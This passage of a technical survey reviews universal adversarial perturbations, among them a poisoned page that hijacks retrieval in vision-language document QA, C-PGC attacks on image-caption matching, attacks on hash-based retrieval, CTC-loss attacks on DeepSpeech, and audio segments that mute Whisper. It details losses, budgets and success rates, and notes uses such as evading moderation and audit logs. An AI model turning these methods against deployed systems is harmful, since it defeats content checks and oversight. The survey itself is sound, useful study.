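If the modality gap makes hubs possible, models without that gap should resist them. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this on systems that answer questions from documents. Such a system stores a screenshot of every page, retrieves the page that best fits a question and passes it to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. The attacker adds one altered page designed to be retrieved first for every question and to make the model reply with a fixed refusal.

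The retrieval part of the loss maximises the total similarity between the altered page and the sample questions. For embeddings of length 1 compared by cosine, this has the same optimum as moving the page towards the centre of the questions, so the attack searches for a hub. A further loss term, with half the weight, pushes the model's answer towards the refusal.

Shereen and colleagues limited the perturbation to 8/255, used 250 steps, and repeated each attack from five starting pages. They ran the attacks on 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, and held out a fifth of the questions for testing. CLIP-L is a general model for matching images and text, while ColPali and GME were trained for document search. The ranges cover three answering models.

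| Retrieval model | Correct page first, no attack (AI / restaurants) | Altered page first (AI) | Altered page first (restaurants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 21% / 13% | 90–98% | 71–73% |
| ColPali | 67% / 48% | 0% | 4–5% |
| GME | 58% / 46% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's claim that CLIP-L always retrieves the altered page first overstates the reported figures, especially for the restaurant reports. The attack's 4–5% success rate against ColPali is two or three successes in about 50 trials. The difference between the models is still very large. CLIP-L is also by far the worst at finding the right page, so few people would choose it for this job.

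Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the embeddings. In CLIP-L, the questions form one cluster and the pages another, so an artificial image can be close to all the questions at once. In ColPali and GME, questions and pages are mixed together, and no single region is near every question. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps, which necessarily distort a space with hundreds of dimensions.

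The paper's other attacks support the explanation better. They promote the altered page for one question, or for five similar ones.

| Questions targeted (AI pages) | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Five similar questions | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| All | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the attack was tested on the same questions used to compute it, so the results somewhat overstate its success. They still show that an attacker can move a page towards one question in ColPali and GME. The attack fails when the page has to be near many questions, which is consistent with the explanation.

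The way ColPali compares embeddings also affects its resistance to the attack. It gives each question and each page many vectors, one for each small piece of text or image. It finds the best match on the page for each question vector, then adds up the match scores. When Shereen and colleagues used the average match instead of the best one, the altered page came first for 25% of questions, up from none. This can't explain GME's resistance, because GME uses a single vector and cosine similarity, as CLIP-L does.

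GME's 0% may be partly due to a weak attack, which used half the budget and a quarter of the steps of the hub experiments and had an extra goal to satisfy. GME still placed the altered page among its first five results for 13% to 19% of questions about AI. A stronger attack might move the page to first place for some of these questions.

### Pulling images and captions apart

A hub leaves every other item in the gallery unchanged. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead presents C-PGC, an attack meant to break the link between images and captions in general. It adds the same noise pattern to every image, with a budget of 12/255, and replaces just one word in each caption with the same substitute.

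Training a model to match images with text raises the similarity of an image to its own caption compared with its similarity to other captions. C-PGC reverses this. For an image with the noise added, let s(t) = exp(cos/τ), where cos is the cosine similarity to caption t and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. The attacker minimises

L = log( Σ s(own captions) / ( Σ s(own captions) + Σ s(wrong captions) ) )

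Suppose there is one right caption and one wrong caption, and τ is 0.1. If the image has a similarity of 0.3 to the right caption and 0 to the wrong one, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is −0.05. If the noise changes these similarities to 0.1 and 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss to −1.31. Another loss term, with a weight of 0.1, pushes the image's embedding away from its original position.

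The attack's success depends heavily on which wrong captions it uses. Fang and colleagues draw a random batch of captions and use those farthest from the clean image, much as the pair-wise loss in image retrieval uses pictures from the farthest cluster. On ALBEF, one of the six models tested, the attack succeeded on 90.1% of caption searches. With randomly chosen wrong captions, it succeeded on 61.9%, less than the 76.5% it reached without the caption loss.

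As in the work of Poursaeed and colleagues on segmentation, a generator network turns fixed random noise into the perturbation. During training, C-PGC's generator also receives the embedding of the matching caption, which provides information about what the perturbation has to disturb. A corresponding generator for text produces the substitute word. The attack masks each word of the caption in turn and replaces the one whose absence changes the embedding most.

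The success rate is the share of searches in which the model no longer ranks a correct item first, counting only those in which it originally did. The table shows white-box results on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. ETU, another universal attack from the same period, changes only the image.

| Model | Finding a caption for an image: C-PGC | ETU | Finding an image for a caption: C-PGC | ETU |
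|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90.1% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| TCL | 94.9% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| X-VLM | 93.3% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 88.9% | 84.1% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 96.5% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| BLIP | 71.8% | 59.5% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

C-PGC is stronger on every model, but only by an average of about 6 percentage points for captions and 3 for images. An attacker can therefore do most of the white-box damage without changing the text. C-PGC assumes the attacker can change both images and captions, which is more access than a seller has.

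These success rates can't be compared directly with the dropping rates for image retrieval, because C-PGC counts a search as spoiled even if the right caption only slips from first place to second. This matters because a user who looks through ten results would often find the right caption even when the first result is wrong. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of CLIP, without any attack, ranked a correct caption first for 78.6% of the Flickr30K images but placed one in the top ten for 98.3%.

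Zheng and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal. No correct caption may remain among the first k results. They return to DeepFool, the per-input method behind the first universal attack on classifiers. An image's score for caption i is the inner product tᵢ · v of the two embeddings, which has the same form as a linear classifier's score with the caption embedding as the weights. The boundary between the right caption y and a wrong caption l is the set of points where both get the same score, and its distance from the image is

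( t_y · v − t_l · v ) / ‖t_y − t_l‖

DeepFool would stop once the image crossed the nearest boundary, which only moves the right caption out of first place. The new method keeps changing the image until it is across k boundaries at once. Computing the distance to every boundary would be slow with thousands of captions, so the method picks the k wrong captions whose embeddings are most similar to the image's. It goes through the training images in turn and adds each change to one shared perturbation.

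The perturbation is usually a patch, though the method can also produce faint noise over the whole image. Zheng and colleagues prefer patches because people can place them in the physical world. When users search for images by text, the attacker can't change what they type, so the attacker adds the same patch to every stored image. This doesn't move the caption's embedding, but it moves the boundaries around it, because the stored images define those boundaries in this kind of search.

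### From distances to bits

All these systems compare embeddings made of real numbers. Large collections can save space and time by storing a hash code instead, a short string of bits. A hashing network computes K numbers for each image and keeps only their signs. The distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. If a and b are codes written with +1 and −1, it equals

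(K − a · b) / 2

Keeping only the signs of the K numbers, like sorting a gallery, leaves no useful gradient. The attacker can replace the sign with a smooth function such as tanh, which also runs from −1 to +1, and optimise that. Many changes to the numbers still don't affect the search. Lowering one from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the code unchanged, and its bit flips only once the number drops below zero, for example to −0.1.

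It is harder for a universal perturbation to flip a given bit in every image, because it would have to lower the number that determines the bit in some images and raise it in others. But spoiling a search doesn't require flipping every bit. If codes have 64 bits and each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a perturbation that pushed all queries to one fixed code would change an average of 32 bits, the expected distance between unrelated images. It would fail only on images whose codes were already close to the fixed one.

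Such a perturbation can also protect privacy, as researchers proposed for facial retrieval in 2024. People add the pattern to photographs of themselves before posting them, so that a face search no longer links them to other photographs of the same person. If the posted photographs end up in the gallery, this is a candidate attack that lowers their rank. The protection could fail if the query carries the same pattern, because the pattern may push both codes in the same direction and leave them close together.

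## How does maximising the CTC loss make a speech recogniser fail?

Changing one letter of a speech recogniser's output, such as turning "test sentence" into "test sentense", hardly helps an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting for this reason. But an attack that garbles most of the text could be useful. *TransferBreaker* (2026) mentions evading transcription, moderation, keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring.

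In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) showed that one fixed noise signal can make a speech recogniser fail on most recordings. They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech. The attack raises the CTC loss, the quantity that training a recogniser like DeepSpeech lowers.

### From sound to letters

DeepSpeech receives a waveform of 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Preprocessing splits the waveform into 50 frames per second and describes each frame by its frequencies. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then computes 28 probabilities for each frame, one each for the letters a to z, the space, and a blank symbol that means "no letter here".

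There are more frames than letters, so the system needs a rule for turning a sequence of symbols into text. It merges neighbouring repeats, then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, "hh–e–ll–lo" becomes "hello". Without the blank between the two groups of l, it would become "helo".

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most likely symbol in each frame and then applies this rule. Beam search, a slower method, follows several candidate texts at once and adds up the probabilities of different sequences that collapse to the same text.

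### The CTC loss

The recordings used for training come with transcripts, but the transcripts don't show when each letter occurs. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, solved this problem by counting every possible timing. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame that collapses to the transcript. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a transcript y for a recording x is the sum over all its alignments π:

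P(y | x) = Σ_π p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_T(π_T)

CTCLoss(x, y) = −log P(y | x)

Here p_t(π_t) is the probability of the alignment's symbol in frame t, and log is the natural logarithm. For 50 letters and 100 frames, the sum covers around 10⁴⁰ alignments (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). The computation is still fast because it merges alignments that have reached the same point in the transcript at the same frame.

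In a simple example, a recording has two frames and the transcript "a", and the only symbols are "a" and the blank. Before the attack, the probability of "a" is 0.6 in the first frame and 0.7 in the second. The attack lowers these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1.

| Symbols in the two frames | Text | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | a | 0.42 | 0.02 |
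| a – | a | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| – a | a | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| – – | empty | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The first three rows all give "a". Their total probability falls from 0.88 to 0.28, so the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.27. The most likely output is now an empty transcript.

The CTC loss depends on the correct transcript's total probability over all possible timings, so noise that only delays a sound by a frame or two raises the loss very little. To raise it a lot, the attacker has to make the transcript unlikely at every timing.

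### Forcing a phrase onto one recording

Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss in the opposite direction. They chose a target phrase t and lowered the loss for that phrase, computing a new perturbation for every recording:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTCLoss(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how much making the recogniser output the phrase matters compared with keeping the noise small. The attack also limited how loud the noise could be, and lowered the limit after each success until it could no longer produce the phrase.

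They measured loudness relative to the speech, in decibels:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ| )

The decibel figure compares the highest peak of the noise with that of the recording. A noise peak one tenth as high as the speech peak gives −20 dB, and each further halving lowers the figure by about 6 dB.

The tests used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection, with ten wrong target phrases for each. The attack succeeded every time, at an average of −31 dB, so the noise peaked at about 2.8% of the speech's peak. Computing one perturbation took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten ran at once. Producing an empty transcript was easier than producing a chosen phrase, and Carlini and Wagner could do it for any recorded phrase at below −45 dB, or about 0.6% of the peak.

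A single gradient-sign step never produced a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first but levelled off well before it was low enough to produce the phrase. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the frequency transform and the recurrent network, which make the output highly nonlinear in the audio samples. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation for images therefore fits speech less well, though a single step still caused some transcription errors.

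They left open whether universal perturbations exist for speech.

### When does a transcription count as broken?

Neekhara and colleagues wanted to exclude trivial successes such as "test sentense", so they scored the attack by character error rate (CER). Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If C(x) is the model's transcript of the clean recording, then

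CER = edit distance between C(x) and C(x + δ) / length of C(x)

An attack succeeds on a recording if the CER exceeds 0.5. "Test sentense" scores 1/13, or about 0.08, and fails.

The reference is the model's own transcript of the clean audio, so the attacker needs no human transcripts and can use any collection of speech. Like the fooling ratio for image classifiers, this score counts changes in the output rather than errors.

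CER can also exceed 1. Deleting every character gives exactly 1, but insertions have no upper limit. Changing "call home" to "um so call home now" adds ten characters to the original nine, so the CER is 1.11, yet the original words are still there. Neekhara and colleagues wanted transcripts from which nobody could work out the original, and a CER above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that. Conversely, changing "do not pay" to "do now pay" reverses the meaning at a CER of only 0.1.

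### Why not DeepFool?

The 2017 algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has an outer loop that handles one training input at a time. Neekhara and colleagues kept this loop but had to replace DeepFool.

DeepFool needs class scores whose boundaries it can approximate by flat surfaces. In speech recognition, every frame has its own boundaries, and crossing the nearest one may not change the transcript. For example, the transcript stays the same if the last frame of a long "a" changes to a blank, and gains only a letter or two if a frame in the middle changes to "e". To push the CER past 0.5, the attack has to cross many boundaries together, and it can't use the CER as a guide because the CER changes only when the decoded text does.

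The replacement looks for an extra push r that raises the CTC loss of the clean transcript:

minimise J(r) = c · ‖r‖² − CTCLoss(x + δ + r, C(x))

while every sample of δ + r stays within the budget ε. The minus sign turns minimising J into maximising the loss. The penalty c · ‖r‖² discourages large pushes, which could undo progress made on other recordings.

The attack skips any recording whose CER already exceeds 0.5 with the current δ added. For every other recording, it starts from r = 0 and repeats the step

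r ← r − α · sign(∇J(r))

The algorithm clips r after each step so that δ + r stays between −ε and ε, stops once the character error rate (CER) passes 0.5, and then adds r to δ. After each full pass, it measures the success rate on validation recordings, whereas the 2017 algorithm measures it on the training set.

The attack backpropagates the gradient of the CTC loss through the whole network and the frequency transform to the individual audio samples. This gradient provides only the direction of each update. The attack uses the character error rate (CER), which isn't part of the objective, to determine which recordings need work and when to stop.

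Neekhara and colleagues report α = 5 and c = 0.5, but these values can't be right as they stand. With c = 0.5, the gradient of the penalty at each sample equals that sample's value of r, so its size is 5 after the first step. The gradient of the CTC loss can't be that large at every sample, because a single step across all 150,000 samples would then raise the loss by almost four million. The penalty would therefore reverse the first step immediately. The code presumably scales the waveform or the penalty in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

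### Fitting one signal to every recording

The perturbation is 150,000 samples long, or about 9.4 seconds. The attacker cuts off its end for shorter recordings and adds zeros for longer ones, so everything after the first 9.4 seconds stays clean. More than half of a 20-second recording would be clean, which would make a CER above 0.5 much harder to reach.

This probably mattered little in the experiment. The version of Common Voice that Neekhara and colleagues used has 582 hours of English in 400,000 recordings, which average 5.2 seconds each. However, the last few seconds of the perturbation were trained on fewer recordings than the first few.

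### How well did it work on DeepSpeech?

Neekhara and colleagues trained on 5,000 randomly chosen recordings and tested on the whole Common Voice validation set. The budget is in units of 16-bit sample values. The third column gives the average decibel value as a share of the speech's peak.

| Budget ε | Average relative loudness | Noise peak as a share of speech peak | Success, training recordings | Success, unseen recordings | Mean CER, unseen recordings |
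|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 0.8% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 0.64 |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 1.2% | 72.8% | 72.5% | 0.82 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 1.6% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 0.95 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 2.4% | 89.5% | 89.06% | 1.11 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 3.2% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 1.07 |

At a budget of 300, the attack succeeded on 89.06% of unseen recordings with noise that peaked at about 2.4% of the speech's peak. Neekhara and colleagues compare this difference in loudness to that between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

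The comparison understates how loud the noise is relative to the speech, because the decibel measure uses only peaks. Speech reaches its peak only briefly and is much quieter the rest of the time, while noise built from gradient signs can stay near its limit throughout, even in the pauses between words. If the average level of the speech were an eighth of its peak and the noise stayed at its limit, the noise would be only about 14 dB below the speech on average. The paper calls the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" but reports no listening test.

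A CER above 1 requires a transcript longer than the clean one, because the edit distance between two texts can't exceed the length of the longer one. Since the mean CER is 1.11, DeepSpeech must have produced extra text for at least some recordings, so the failures can't all be empty transcripts like the one in the two-frame example. Short recordings probably raise the average, since a few extra words are a lot compared with a one-word transcript.

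There was hardly any overfitting, with a gap of at most 2.8 points between training and unseen recordings. However, the algorithm checks its success on validation recordings to decide when to stop, and Neekhara and colleagues also used a validation set to choose c. If the "unseen" results came from these recordings, they are too good, but probably only slightly, because choosing a stopping time and a single constant leaves little room for overfitting.

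A single signal for all recordings has to be louder than one computed for each recording. Carlini and Wagner, also using DeepSpeech and Common Voice, made individual recordings transcribe entirely as silence with noise below −45 dB. The universal noise needed more than four times that amplitude to succeed on 89% of recordings, and at −41.9 dB it succeeded on only 56%. However, an attacker can add the finished universal signal to live speech without further computing, while the per-input attack needs the recording in advance and minutes of computing.

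### Numbers that don't match

The paper contradicts itself in a few places. For example, the text gives a success rate of 80.47% for training on 1,000 recordings at a budget of 200, but the table gives the same figure for 5,000 recordings. Two separate runs are unlikely to match to the second decimal, so one of the recording counts is probably wrong. The claim that 1,000 recordings are enough may still be roughly true, but this figure can't support it.

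The second mismatch affects the comparison with random noise. To test whether the structure of the signal matters, Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with uniform random noise that had the same maximum. They report a 65% success rate for the universal perturbation at a budget of 100, but their table lists 57.5% on training recordings and 56.1% on unseen ones. They give no number for the random noise, only a plot and the statement that its success rate was substantially lower.

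Giving the random noise and the universal perturbation the same maximum, ε, also favours the perturbation somewhat. Uniform noise spreads its values evenly between −ε and ε, so its average (root-mean-square) level is 58% of ε. Noise that stays at its limit has an average level of ε, which is about 1.7 times as high, or nearly 5 dB. A fairer test would match the average levels. It seems unlikely that 5 dB explains the whole difference, but it's hard to say without a number for the random noise.

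On unseen recordings, both success and CER fall slightly between budgets of 300 and 400, contrary to the paper's statement that both increase with the budget. The drop in success is less than one percentage point, and the paper gives no measure of spread, so the attack probably levels off at around 300.

### A high loss is not the same as a high error rate

The attack raises the CTC loss and hopes that the CER will follow. Often it does, but the two can come apart.

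Suppose a recording of "test sentence" has 13 frames, one for each character, so only one alignment is possible. One perturbation lowers the probability of the "c" to one in a million, makes "s" the most likely symbol in that frame and leaves the other correct characters with probabilities near 1. The loss is 13.8, and the output is "test sentense", with a CER of 0.08. Another perturbation lowers the probability of every correct character to 0.4 and assigns the remaining 0.6 to a letter that isn't in the phrase. The loss is only 11.9, but greedy decoding gets every character wrong, and the CER is 1.

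The same mismatch between the loss and the decoded text can occur without an attack. In *CTC Loss Unexpected Behaviour*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user built an example in which the right symbol got a probability of about 25% and each of the others a little over 9%. Greedy decoding returned the right text, but the loss was not low because most of the probability belonged to other texts. In one of Carlini and Wagner's examples, the target phrase appeared as soon as its loss fell below 10, still far from zero.

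The gradient makes things worse for the attacker. Graves and colleagues worked out how the loss responds to the network's raw score for symbol k in frame t, before the scores become probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, the gradient is

p_t(k) − s_t(k)

where s_t(k) is the share of the transcript's total probability that comes from alignments with symbol k in frame t. In the first frame of the two-frame example, "a" starts at 0.6 and its share is (0.42 + 0.18)/0.88 = 0.68, so the gradient is −0.08. After the attack, "a" is at 0.2 and its share is 0.71, which gives −0.51. The loss is now over six times as sensitive to a letter that the model has already lost.

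In the "test sentense" example, the gradient for the missing "c" is close to −1, while a letter that still has a probability of 0.99 gets about −0.01. An attacker who follows this gradient mostly works on the letter that is already wrong. Metzen and colleagues had a similar problem in segmentation and removed pixels from the loss once the attack had succeeded on them. The problem is worse here because an untargeted loss has no upper limit.

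Two features of the speech attack probably reduce the problem. The sign step moves each audio sample by the same amount, however small its gradient, and samples near a letter that is still correct mostly affect that letter. The loop also moves to the next recording once the current one's CER passes 0.5, so one badly mistranscribed recording can't dominate the training.

Other researchers have tried to include the error measure in the loss. *Houdini* (2017), a per-input attack, multiplies the error measure by a probability taken from the model's scores. The product has a usable gradient and approaches the true error as the model becomes more certain of its output. For speech, the attack combines the model's smooth probabilities with the word error rate, the usual score for recognisers, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition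 with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) changed the CTC objective to train a network to minimise its expected transcription error directly. An attacker could presumably maximise the same quantity, but Neekhara and colleagues didn't test this.

Plain CTC maximisation is still used. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses it for untargeted per-input attacks and limits the noise's total energy relative to the speech. *SUAD* (2025) uses it to train a universal perturbation that defends voice assistants against hidden commands, which an attacker can send as ultrasound through a solid surface. The defender emits the perturbation, also on an ultrasonic carrier, so that the assistant mis-transcribes the commands. The optimisation is nearly the same as before, using clipped gradient-sign steps to raise the CTC loss. According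 to the paper, training continues until the perturbation succeeds on the test set, so results on that set are a poor guide to how well the defence would work on new commands.

### Sounds with a single label

Many audio systems assign one label to a clip, such as "gun shot" or the spoken command "stop", rather than producing text. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked such classifiers with two methods in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*.

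Their first method is the 2017 loop with another per-input attack in place of DeepFool. The second, which they call the penalty method, drops the loop and optimises one perturbation over a batch of clips. For an untargeted attack it minimises the average of

SPL(δ) + c · max( Z_y − (largest Zⱼ among the other classes), −κ )

SPL is the sound pressure level of the noise, which depends on its average power rather than its peak. Z_y is the classifier's raw score for the correct class. For a targeted attack, the second term instead pushes the chosen class above all others. The attack keeps working on a clip until a wrong class leads by the constant κ, which was 40 in the untargeted tests. Beyond that margin it gains nothing more from the clip, whereas under the CTC loss it can keep gaining from a single transcript without limit.

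This works because a clip has one correct score to beat. A transcript has a score for every frame and no fixed timing, so applying the same margin requires choosing an alignment first. For single recordings, Carlini and Wagner first found a solution with the CTC loss, kept its alignment, and then used a similar loss that ignores frames where the target symbol already has the highest score. This lowered the average noise from −31 to −38 dB, but the result worked reliably only against greedy decoding.

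Abdoli and colleagues tested five classifiers that sort city sounds into ten classes, using 1,000 training clips. They also tested the winning model from a 2017 spoken-command competition, using 3,000 training clips. The table shows success on unseen clips, averaged over the five classifiers for the city sounds.

| Task | Untargeted, loop | Untargeted, penalty method | Targeted, loop | Targeted, penalty method |
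|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sounds | 70.8% | 87.0% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Spoken commands | 83.4% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 85.0% |

The largest improvement was on a plain convolutional network, where the untargeted attack's success rate rose from 41.2% to 87.6%. The loop had reached 91.1% on that network's training clips, so it had badly overfitted.

Louder noise explains only part of the penalty method's advantage. In the untargeted tests on city sounds, its perturbations were louder on four of the five networks, and by about 2 dB on average. On the fifth, SincNet, it did better with quieter noise. The two methods perform almost equally well on spoken commands. Abdoli and colleagues say that both brought the competition model's accuracy close to random guessing, but accuracy was still 19%, while guessing uniformly among the model's 32 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

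Trained on a single clip of city sound, the penalty method produced noise that changed the label of 69.8% of unseen clips on average, or forced a chosen label on 60.2%. The loop can't do this well with one clip because it stops as soon as that clip's label changes, which happens almost immediately.

These perturbations were also much louder than those used on DeepSpeech. In the untargeted tests, the penalty method's noise peaked at 4% to 30% of the clip's peak for city sounds and at 8% for spoken commands. Transcription therefore doesn't seem harder to attack than classification, even though a CER above 0.5 is a stricter test of success than a changed label. But the models, clip lengths and ways of limiting the noise all differ, so these results don't establish that recognisers are weaker than classifiers.

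The attack on DeepSpeech uses the one-at-a-time loop that the penalty method outperformed on most of these classifiers. Neekhara and colleagues didn't compare this loop with optimising a loss averaged over many recordings, so their 89% success rate may understate what an attacker could do with the same budget.

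## Can a universal perturbation work without CTC, or force a chosen transcript?

The attack on DeepSpeech raises the CTC loss, so it only works on recognisers that assign a symbol to every audio frame. Many current recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, produce text differently, so attacking them requires a different loss. The DeepSpeech attack was also untargeted, and forcing one chosen transcript onto every recording is usually harder, though some recognisers are easy to make output an empty transcript.

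### How transducers and attention-based recognisers produce text

Modern recognisers start with an encoder, a network that turns the audio into a sequence of vectors. A CTC recogniser then picks a symbol for each vector independently of the others.

A transducer also processes the recording in order, but each output also depends on the text it has produced so far. At each frame it either adds a piece of text or outputs a blank, which moves it on to the next frame. Its training loss, like the CTC loss, covers all possible timings of the text.

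An attention-based recogniser has no fixed link between frames and text. Its decoder produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes attention weights, which set how much each part of the recording counts. It stops when it produces a special end-of-text token. The probability of a transcript y for a recording x is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

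The training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of this product. The decoder doesn't output symbol probabilities for individual frames, so an attacker can't compute a CTC loss for it.

### Adding the sound or placing it first

Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, used the same method on all three types. They chose a target text t and minimised

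Σ_x ℓ(x with δ applied, t), with ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where ℓ is the attacked model's own training loss. The attack is white-box, and they made no attempt to hide the sound. In most tests, ε was the full range of 16-bit audio.

The three recognisers had nearly the same encoder and around ten million parameters each. Lu and colleagues trained the models and the perturbations on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Each perturbation lasted four seconds. They either overlaid it on the start of the speech or played it before the speech (prepending), which they left unchanged.

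An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the target exactly. The ranges below cover two test sets, one of clear speech and one of more difficult speech.

| Recogniser | Empty text, added | Empty text, prepended | "thank you", added | "thank you", prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | 99.4–99.7% | 99.4–99.5% | 98.7–99.5% | 99.9% |
| Transducer | 14.7–19.0% | 41.2–47.4% | 1.9–2.8% | 35.7–37.8% |
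| CTC | 3.3–4.8% | 1.0–1.3% | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one example, and they explain the top row. The weights fell almost entirely on the beginning of the recording, where the perturbation was. The decoder produced the target and then the end-of-text token, without transcribing the rest of the speech.

Transducers and CTC recognisers can't skip ahead like this. Four seconds of added noise leaves the rest of a longer recording clean, and the transducer transcribes the clean part. Attacks on the transducer succeeded far less often on recordings longer than four seconds. A longer perturbation, like the 9.4-second one for DeepSpeech, might have worked better.

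When the sound came before the speech, the transducer failed about equally often at every speech length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the sound puts the decoder's recurrent part into a bad state, which spoils everything that follows.

They attribute the CTC model's resistance to the model choosing each symbol independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the recording, so a sound at the start can still influence later frames. A CTC model also has no end-of-text token. To get an empty transcript, the attacker must make the blank the most likely symbol at every frame where the model would have output a letter, whereas an attention-based decoder only has to predict end-of-text as its first token.

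The attention-based model was also fragile without any attack. Four seconds of silence before the clear speech raised its word error rate (WER, the word-level equivalent of CER) from 4.9% to 11.9%. The CTC model's WER stayed at 3.6%.

These perturbations were loud. The noise added to the transducer's input peaked at twice the level of the speech, and the sound prepended to force an empty transcript peaked at about two thirds of that level. Lowering ε to 2,000, still several times the budgets used on DeepSpeech, cut the transducer's figure from 41–47% to between 3% and 4%.

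### Why is one exact text harder than any wrong text?

The CTC model resisted targeted attacks better than the other two models, but an untargeted attack disrupted it the most. In this attack, Lu and colleagues raised the loss of the correct transcript, as in the DeepSpeech attack. The WER on the two test sets was 106% and 121% for the CTC model, compared with 88% and 101% for the transducer and 76% and 101% for the attention-based model.

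An untargeted attack can turn each recording into a different wrong text, and parts of the original may survive. In one example from the attention-based model, the phrase "anything else he said" was still transcribed correctly. A targeted attack has to suppress everything the speaker said and produce the same words in the same order every time. *TransferBreaker* notes that a recogniser guaranteed to resist untargeted attacks would also resist targeted ones, but that the reverse does not hold.

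Longer targets are much harder. These are the results for prepended sounds on the attention-based model.

| Target | Words | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 1 | 99.8–100% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 92.0–95.7% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.9–71.8% |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | 10 | 1.6–2.0% |
| A sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

Some decline is unavoidable because every word has to be right. If each word came out correctly 95% of the time, six words would succeed on 74% of recordings and ten words on 60%. The measured drop from about 70% to 2% is far steeper, so something else must also lower the success rate. The four-second limit may contribute. Lu and colleagues report that the perturbations contain sounds similar to those of the target words, and ten words take about four seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The result for "carpe diem"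 suggests that rare words are also harder.

Success also depended on training with many recordings. Lu and colleagues made five perturbations, each from a single recording, to make the attention-based model output an empty transcript. These worked on only 0.7% of unseen recordings in one test set and 2.7% in the other.

### Muting Whisper

The easiest target in these experiments, an empty transcript, became the basis of an attack on a widely used recogniser. Whisper is an attention-based model, and its decoder begins with special tokens that give the language and the task, either transcription or translation into English. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound a that makes the end-of-text token the very first output. If a ⊕ xⱼ is recording j with the sound in front of it, they maximised

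Σⱼ log P( y₁ = end of text | a ⊕ xⱼ ), with ‖a‖∞ ≤ 0.02

Only the first token matters, because decoding stops once the end-of-text token appears. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 audio samples, and its amplitude is capped at 2% of the largest value the waveform can take. Raina and colleagues trained a separate segment for each of eight models on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings. The table shows the share of unseen LibriSpeech recordings with an empty transcript.

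| Model size | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% |

A random segment muted nothing. The trained segments also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers, muting between 92.4% and 100% of them. Training took from about half an hour to 8.4 hours on one graphics card. For the two base models, it took two or three attempts from different random starts.

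The recordings that the attack failed to mute were mostly long. For the multilingual medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the muted recordings. The attack still reduced the 43-word average to 25, almost entirely by deleting text.

Muting was less reliable when Whisper had to translate foreign speech instead of transcribing English. The segment for the tiny model still muted at least 94% of recordings in French, German, Russian and Korean, but the one for the medium model muted only 11% to 51%. This test changed both the language and the task, so either or both could have weakened the attack.

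### One segment for several models

A segment that muted every version of Whisper would be more useful to an attacker. Raina and colleagues tried training one segment on several English-only models together and kept the best of three attempts.

| Models in the training | tiny muted | base muted | small muted | medium muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, base | 99.4% | about 0% | – | – |
| tiny, base, small | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | – |
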